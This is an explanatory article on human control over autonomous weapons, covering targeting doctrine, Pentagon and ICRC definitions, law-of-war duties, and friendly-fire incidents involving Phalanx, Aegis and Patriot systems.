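# Armed robots in war and the doctrine of keeping a human in the loop

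## Degrees of human control over a weapon

An armed robot is a weapon in which a machine does part of the work of an attack: searching for targets, choosing them, following them or steering into them. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger. Armies have sent remote-controlled ground vehicles with machine guns to war, and in Ukraine drones steer themselves over the last stretch once jamming has cut the radio link. Some of the software involved only proposes targets to officers. Under one doctrine, a human should stay "in the loop" when a weapon uses force. How much a person must do to meet that requirement depends on which steps make up the loop and which of them the person carries out.

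### The targeting cycle

The loop is a sequence of steps that soldiers call the targeting cycle or the kill chain. In its joint targeting manual for all US forces, the Department of Defense (2018) divides it into six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, staff detect a possible target and sort it. It may be a target already on the plan, a new one that needs quick action, or one that can wait for slower planning. If it is of no interest, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list. In the fix step, they point more sensors at the object until they have identified it, located it precisely enough to hit, and estimated how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, they keep it in view. If they lose it, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

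The fourth step, confusingly called "target", includes the decision to attack. Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, pick a weapon and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Then somebody with the authority decides whether to approve the attack. All this can take a long time. In the next step, "engage", a crew receives the order and carries it out. The crew should keep checking the target's identity throughout, in case something changes that affects the decision. The last step is to assess whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether a second strike is worthwhile.

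Machines can do some of the work at every step. Radar can find a target, image-recognition software can identify it, a seeker in a missile's nose can track it, and a guidance computer can steer the missile. The Department of Defense describes finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as depending mostly on sensors, while targeting and engaging depend on people and decisions. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

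Automating the early steps affects human control even though a person still approves the attack at step four, because that person relies on the results of the first three steps. If software found the object and labelled it a rocket launcher, the officer bases the decision on that label.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control over a weapon has three terms. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk to treaty diplomats by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains the first two plainly. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine doesn't wait, but a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets with nobody able to step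 in. If the person does nothing, whether because of doubt, distraction or a dead radio, a machine with a human in the loop stays stopped, while one with a human on the loop carries on.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the official American categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

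| Loop term | If the person does nothing | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The weapon does not attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | The weapon attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | The weapon attacks, and nobody could have stopped it | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The match is only rough, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also found. For one thing, the Pentagon classes supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so an American official may call a weapon autonomous whether or not a person is supervising it.

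After a pilot picks a target and launches a "fire and forget" missile, nobody may be able to call it back. Judged by the moment of impact, the human is out of the loop, but the Pentagon classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. It classifies missiles whose seekers find the target only after launch the same way, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen target when it switches on, so the classification depends partly on how crews fire the missile.

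The Pentagon permits a semi-autonomous weapon to perform nearly every function, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. The operator must still decide which targets or target groups to attack.

As Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often assume it does. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. Campaigners and many states prefer a different standard, meaningful human control.

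### A function in a given use

Autonomy describes one job that a machine does on one occasion more than it describes the machine itself. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Precision-guided munitions move and detonate by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person picks the target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, picks out targets automatically with motion detectors, while people decide where it stands and, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, when it fires.

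The same machine can also change category without new parts. The American arms company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can fly a whole mission by itself, recognising and tracking targets on the way. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call once an Altius has identified a potential target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security concluded that militaries could use the drone as an autonomous weapon and reportedly use it as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence for that reported use is thin, because it rests on the manufacturer's account of practice in the field. An investigator examining a recovered drone might establish what its software could do, but would need orders and logs to learn whether anybody approved the strike.

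The term "autonomy" is confusing partly because it covers three ideas, which another article in Just Security separates: the division of command between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. Complexity is probably the most misleading of the three. Landmines are among the simplest weapons, yet no person chooses who sets them off. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, its sensors trigger an attack on whatever matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, a heat signature or a weight. Mines meet that definition even though they contain no artificial intelligence. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.

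### One drone, three missions

A small drone that carries a camera and an explosive charge, and destroys itself by flying into its target, can be sent out in three ways.

(a) The pilot steers the drone by live video until it hits. The person is in the loop in the fullest sense, because the pilot chooses the target and can turn the drone away until the last moment. The pilot knows what the camera shows, though the picture may be poor. This drone belongs to none of the Pentagon's categories, because the directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

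(b) The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen from a kilometre away, and software flies the weapon the rest of the way. This is terminal guidance, and the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous whether or not the pilot can still intervene after marking the target. The ICRC agrees that locking on to a target somebody has already picked does not make a weapon autonomous. The pilot chose this particular vehicle and knew how it looked at the moment of marking. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds. During that time, the pilot can still call off the attack if the radio link holds and the controls allow it. If the link is lost, nobody can respond if the crew climbs out with their hands up or a bus pulls alongside.

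(c) A commander draws a box on a map and sends the drone to attack any tank inside it. The drone is now an autonomous weapon system. Choosing tanks does not count as selecting a target, because the Pentagon does not consider a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, to be a specific target group. If an operator watches the video feed and can abort in time, the weapon is operator-supervised and the human is on the loop. Otherwise the human is out of the loop. At launch, the commander knows the edges of the box, the profile that the software treats as a tank, how long the drone can stay up, and what intelligence has reported about the area, but not which tank the drone will hit, when, or who will be standing next to it. As CNAS (2016) observed, humans program and launch even a fully autonomous weapon.

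Some missions fall between (b) and (c). Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The mission starts out as semi-autonomous because a particular formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's choice of target has become something close to "any tank in the area", and the mission has moved from one category towards the other during the flight, although nobody changed an order.

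### What the law of war asks of the attacker

The gaps in what these people knew matter legally because the law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not on the drone. Three of these duties are the most relevant here.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians may be attacked only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may not be attacked once they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, brings a definite military advantage. An enemy tank usually meets this test, but a civilian truck meets it only while it is being used for a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers to the front. The ICRC therefore wants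 states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to judge this beforehand from what is reasonably foreseeable, and there is no formula for doing so. Attacking a tank may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a full hospital. The pilot in (a) can see where the tank is, while the commander in (c) had to allow for both possibilities.

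The rule on precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The pilot in (a) can cancel until the end. In (b), cancelling may become impossible if the radio link is lost, and in an unsupervised version of (c), it is impossible after launch. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use a different weapon if one is feasible and would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

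As the ICRC reads the law, the commander in (c) must be satisfied before launch that every strike the drone could make, anywhere in the box and at any time during the flight, would be lawful. That seems achievable for a short flight over empty desert, but it is hard to see how anyone could honestly be satisfied of it for a town. The ICRC is an authority on this law, but it is also pressing for a new treaty. It acknowledges disagreement over some underlying legal questions, such as whether an "attack" begins when the commander activates the weapon or when the weapon picks out a tank. The three duties themselves are better established. They are set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has not joined, but the ICRC also lists them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

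### When the person approves too easily

A person can hold the decision and still not exercise much judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Firlej and Taeihagh describe people going along with a machine's decision even when it is wrong. They add that operators both overestimate and underestimate what machines can do, and that people may lose their skill at tasks they hand over. American diplomats made a similar point at the UN talks on autonomous weapons: an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes that a machine recommends exercises little judgment, if any. (They had their own reason for saying so, since Washington prefers the word "judgment" to "control".)

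Time pressure can weaken the human's role just as much. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon that selects its own targets and gives its supervisor a veto, but very little time to use it. That supervisor is on the loop by the definitions above, but they leave open whether the supervisor controls the weapon.

People also make mistakes when no machine is making the choice. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon wounded two Rangers. He still wants a human to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions between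 his sources might have changed the outcome. This is one officer's recollection seventeen years later, but the error plainly came from bad information rather than a lack of human control.

The presence of a human in the loop therefore reveals very little about a strike, and it is more useful to ask what the person decided, what they knew at the time, and how long they had to decide.

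## Automatic ship defences: Aegis and Phalanx since 1980

Navies began to let weapons fire without a separate human decision because anti-ship missiles leave very little time for one. A missile flying a few metres above the waves is hidden by the curve of the Earth until it is quite close, and it travels at about 300 metres a second.

### The time budget

An antenna at height h has its horizon at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the lower atmosphere, and engineers allow for that by using a radius a third larger than the true 6,371 km. With h in metres, the horizon in kilometres then works out at about 4.12 × √h. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can detect it once the two meet:

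distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 16 m above the water and a missile 5 m above it, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 86 seconds after it comes over the horizon.

The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose they want to hit the missile 10 km from the ship, to leave room for a second attempt, and their interceptor averages 600 metres a second. The missile takes 52 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 10 km mark, and the interceptor takes 17 seconds to get there. That leaves 35 seconds to detect the missile, identify it, decide and launch. Against a supersonic missile flying at 700 metres a second, the crew would have about six seconds. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has to divide that time among them.

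Phalanx, the gun that many warships carry as a last resort, opens fire at roughly 1.85 km (one nautical mile). A missile at 300 metres a second covers that distance in six seconds. The first bullets leave the barrel at 1,100 metres a second and, ignoring air resistance, meet the missile after 1.3 seconds, when it is about 1,450 m away. The gun then has less than five seconds to break it up, and not all of that time is useful, because the wreckage of a missile hit at close range can still strike the ship. An officer who took three seconds to read a screen and press a button would use up half of the six seconds. The supersonic missile covers the same distance in 2.6 seconds, so asking for approval at that stage isn't realistic.

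Leaving an automatic defence inactive also carries risks. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The crew expected no attack and had their Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

### Phalanx

The US Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and ordered production the next year, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. In 1980 the carrier USS Coral Sea became the first ship to carry the full installation. Phalanx consists of a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon, two radars and a computer on one swivelling mount, and needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water.

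The Phalanx search radar measures the range, speed, height and heading of nearby airborne objects. The computer discards anything moving away, anything that could not turn to hit the ship, and anything outside a speed range that the operator can adjust. If an object passes these tests, the mount swings towards it and a second, more precise radar takes over at about 8 km. When the odds of a hit are good enough, the system either fires or recommends firing to the operator, depending on how the crew has set it. Newer versions fire 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them, a process known as "closed loop" control. The Federation of American Scientists lists search, detection, tracking, threat evaluation, firing and kill assessment as automatic, with a manual override, so a single mount can carry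 out nearly the whole targeting cycle.

The computer's tests do not identify the object. Phalanx does not read the transponder signals by which aircraft identify themselves, so a friendly jet on the wrong course at the wrong speed qualifies as a target. The crew makes its main decisions beforehand, when it chooses the automatic or manual mode, sets the speed limits and switches "hold fire" on or off. In automatic mode the human is "on the loop" as a supervisor, but has only five seconds and can do little once the gun starts firing. The Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

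Accidents have happened in both modes. In October 1989, the USS El Paso shot down a target drone during an exercise off the American East Coast, and its Phalanx fired at the drone again as it fell. Bullets hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

Sixteen months later, during the Gulf War, a false alarm set off another Phalanx. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts that on 25 February 1991 the British destroyer HMS Exeter spotted smoke ashore and warned nearby ships that an Iraqi missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to decoy missiles. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the cloud and fired. Four rounds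 hit the Missouri, injuring nobody. People made the original mistake, and the setting they had chosen let the gun fire without anyone confirming the threat.

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx while the plane was towing a target for it west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected safely. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem. By October, the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japanese investigators blamed human error, because the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone confirmed where the plane was.

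### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis works at longer range than Phalanx and leaves people more to do. It links a powerful radar, the SPY-1, to computers, displays and long-range missiles, and can track more than a hundred objects at once. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes it as the first Navy system capable of "a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare".

The crew chooses how automatic it is. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Broadly, operators start each step in manual operation, while in semiautomatic operation the computer prepares an engagement and a person has to approve it. In automatic operation, the system engages whatever meets the conditions the crew has set, unless someone stops it. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*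 describes the same choice in a related Navy system, which either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons.

The crew sets those conditions in doctrine statements, which are if-then rules typed into the computer. Some of the statements in force on the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988 are public. One labelled unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another alerted an operator to any inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 miles away. Statements that cover firing work the same way. A crew expecting sea-skimming missiles might tell the system to engage anything unidentified that approaches from the direction of the enemy coast, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second.

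With such a statement active, the human judgment about a shot may date from hours before it, when somebody picked the numbers. Like the commander who draws a box on a map for a drone, the crew doesn't know what will match. (The US Army's Patriot batteries, which also have an automatic mode, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.)

Crews have several ways to prevent a missile from launching until a person acts. On the Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, could release weapons, and a missile launch required somebody to turn a physical key, as the captain did on 3 July 1988. A Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a setting in which the system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion", but cannot fire until operators take further steps.

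### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the morning almost second by second from the ship's data tapes. At 10:13 local time the cruiser opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar picked it up at once. Just over seven minutes later, two missiles hit it and killed all 290 people aboard.

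| | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing all the way, past 12,000 feet when the captain turned the key | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 380 knots | Accelerating; 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards |
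| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, some 3 miles off its centre line | Veering into an attack position |

(Mode II is a military signal, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III.)

The mistaken F-14 identification came from the separate device that the identification supervisor used to question aircraft transponders. The device collects replies from one patch of sky, which does not follow the aircraft unless the operator moves it. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left the device set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because a layer of humid air was carrying radio signals far beyond their normal range that day. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen in front of the commanders, where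 the guess then appeared alongside the radar data.

The sailor coordinating the air picture then began reporting, over a crowded voice circuit and eventually by shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His console showed it climbing. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats had a similar display but passed the reports on without looking at it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats, learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Meanwhile a gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

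More than one human was in the loop. Rogers asked his superior, the commander of the task force, for permission to engage. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data and had to rely on the Vincennes's identification of the aircraft. The warnings went unanswered. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to think they were meant for him. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away. The delay was a sign of caution, but during it he received only more of the same reports.

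Manual steps delayed the launch but did not make anyone check the target. An operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times without success, because the officer who had to authorize it kept pressing the wrong buttons.

An officer stood up and told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Someone also looked for the flight in the printed schedule but missed it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

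### Machine error or human expectation

Commentators in 1988 asked how a system as expensive as Aegis could mistake an airliner for a fighter. Before the Pentagon published its findings, Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that they blamed human error rather than the system. Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew, once convinced that it faced an attacking F-14, unconsciously bent new information to fit. The crew had reason to expect such an attack because intelligence had warned of one around the 4th of July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and everyone remembered the Stark. Ships were also under a standing order to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

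The Navy was investigating its own officers and flagship technology, and it cleared both. But its central finding rests on recorded data, and observations by the crew of a second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, support that data. The finding also contradicted the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had initially described a plane diving outside its corridor.

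The design of the system still deserves some of the blame. The large screens could not show altitude, so commanders had to read it off a small display or listen to somebody else. Crowe wanted a "climbing" or "descending" indicator added to the large screens, and Fogarty recommended looking into a device whose coverage area would move with the selected aircraft. The computers had also renumbered the airliner's track early on, and the old number later passed to a friendly aircraft over 100 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 that the crew reported. Investigators ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the same number at once, but somebody could still have called up the old number. Nobody could check what the captain and his advisers had called up, because the system did not save that data.

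On balance, stress and expectation explain the crew's actions better than automation does. Automation bias fits only their response to the stray transponder reading, because after that they trusted one another over the machine.

The commanders who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings would have compelled the captain to fire anyway. If Crowe was right, better displays would not have saved the airliner, and the fault lay in what counted as evidence of an attack. The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and it was giving off no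 hostile radar signals. His judgement is only a partial test of Crowe's view, because the aircraft was not flying at his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

### The Red Sea, 2024

Aegis ships faced the threat they were designed for when the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at shipping in the Red Sea. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, about six seconds from impact at subsonic speed, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

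The worst known misidentification of that campaign involved the cruiser USS Gettysburg, a sister ship of the Vincennes. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters from the carrier it was escorting, the USS Harry S. Truman. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the other missed a second jet so narrowly that the aircraft shook in the missile's wake.

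The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser had mistaken the destroyed jet, which was returning from a raid on Houthi targets, for an incoming missile. The two can be confused because an aircraft landing on a carrier, like an anti-ship missile, is low, descending and heading for the ships. The crew also had reason to expect missiles. According to The War Zone, the strike group had entered the Red Sea a week before and launched its first attack on Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

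The Navy published its findings a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarizes the 152-page investigation as a quick series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, begins with "a lack of integrated training opportunities". The Vincennes had also missed training in 1988, when it left for the Gulf at a few days' notice and skipped two exercises meant to prepare it for the region. Fogarty had nevertheless considered its crew adequately trained and found nobody culpable. This time, officials insisted that the shootdown had been preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

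## The Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system, mounted on trucks and trailers, that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The pilot of a third jet fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

### From track to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. Its computer classifies each radar track as unknown, friendly or hostile, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter. The battery may engage any track classified as hostile. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinates them.

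The computer also works out what kind of object it is tracking, mainly from how the object flies. It has criteria for ballistic missiles, for example, and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and so threaten the battery. It also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically in code. The computer treats a missing reply as evidence that the object is hostile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

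*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how operators' control over an engagement depends on the system's mode. Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist, in later years at the Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop, and the battery doesn't fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, and the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, but automatic mode otherwise gives them few points at which to influence an engagement. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

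Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war trusting the mode too much.

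### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was starting its descent to an air base in Kuwait. (Some official documents give the date as 22 March, which it still was in London.) A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and it did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

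The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the US Army had trained them to engage early and trust the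 system.

A person decided to launch in this case, and the decision complied with the rules of engagement. The American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that US Central Command, which ran the war, had concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and had found no negligence.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. It is unclear how the Patriot's computer had classified the jet, or how many seconds the pilot had to respond. StrategyPage's *Air Defense*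 (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, which would mean nobody was supervising it. However, a brief item on a military news site is weak evidence.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

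This safeguard failed on 2 April. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad to their carrier, past Patriot batteries covering the Army's advance near Karbala. One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the command post. Seconds later, another battery reported one heading for itself and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others seem more credible, according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The batteries fired two missiles within seconds. According to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Lieutenant Nathan White saw the launch and tried to evade, but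 the missiles destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds.

Experts disagree about what the computer got wrong. Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. He says there was no missile, and that the interceptor, searching for one with its own seeker, found White's jet instead. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, concluded that the computer had misclassified White's jet. An early-warning aircraft was already reporting the F/A-18s as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched those reports to its own tracks, and the operator gave the order without examining the track data. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, suggests that when Patriot radars close to one another follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile track, which might reconcile the two accounts.

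In both accounts, the order was given before the second look that commanders had wanted, and the Patriot system, which was in automatic mode, then fired.

### A sky full of friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

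The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems also shared much less data than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and the airspace was full of coalition aircraft. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) in 30 days, against the nine missile engagements. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though its figures work out closer to 4,600 to 1.

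That ratio matters because it determines how far an operator should trust an alarm. Suppose that the computer recognises every real missile but also labels a small fraction of friendly sorties as missiles. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × error rate)

| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
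| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

In Iraq, even if a computer had correctly identified 99.9% of friendly aircraft, more than four out of five of its alarms would have been false. In the kind of battle its designers had in mind, with 100 enemy missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the same computer would raise a false alarm about once in ten battles, and an operator who fired at every alarm would almost always be right. Training crews to trust the system made sense for that kind of battle but not for Iraq.

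These error rates are invented, and the real one isn't public. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US batteries made only eleven engagements in the whole war, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), so 18% of their targets were friendly. False alarms were probably more common than shootdowns. A CBS-11 News (2004) reporter with a Patriot battery found evidence that friendly aircraft were appearing on the battery's screens as incoming missiles. In a passage preserved in the AI Incident Database, the reporter describes a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

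The example also simplifies by treating errors as random. A Tornado with a failed transponder will look like a missile every time it descends towards a battery, so tighter criteria could have eliminated that kind of error. But each sortie could pass many radars. The Board estimated that the 60 or so coalition batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, and at that scale even a one-in-a-million error will probably occur at least once.

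### Trust, training and design

In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found two main problems. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to monitor the rest, which people do badly. Crews also showed automation bias, or uncritical trust in the machine. The team put little blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. After 1991, the Army had cut their training and the experience it required of them. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking.

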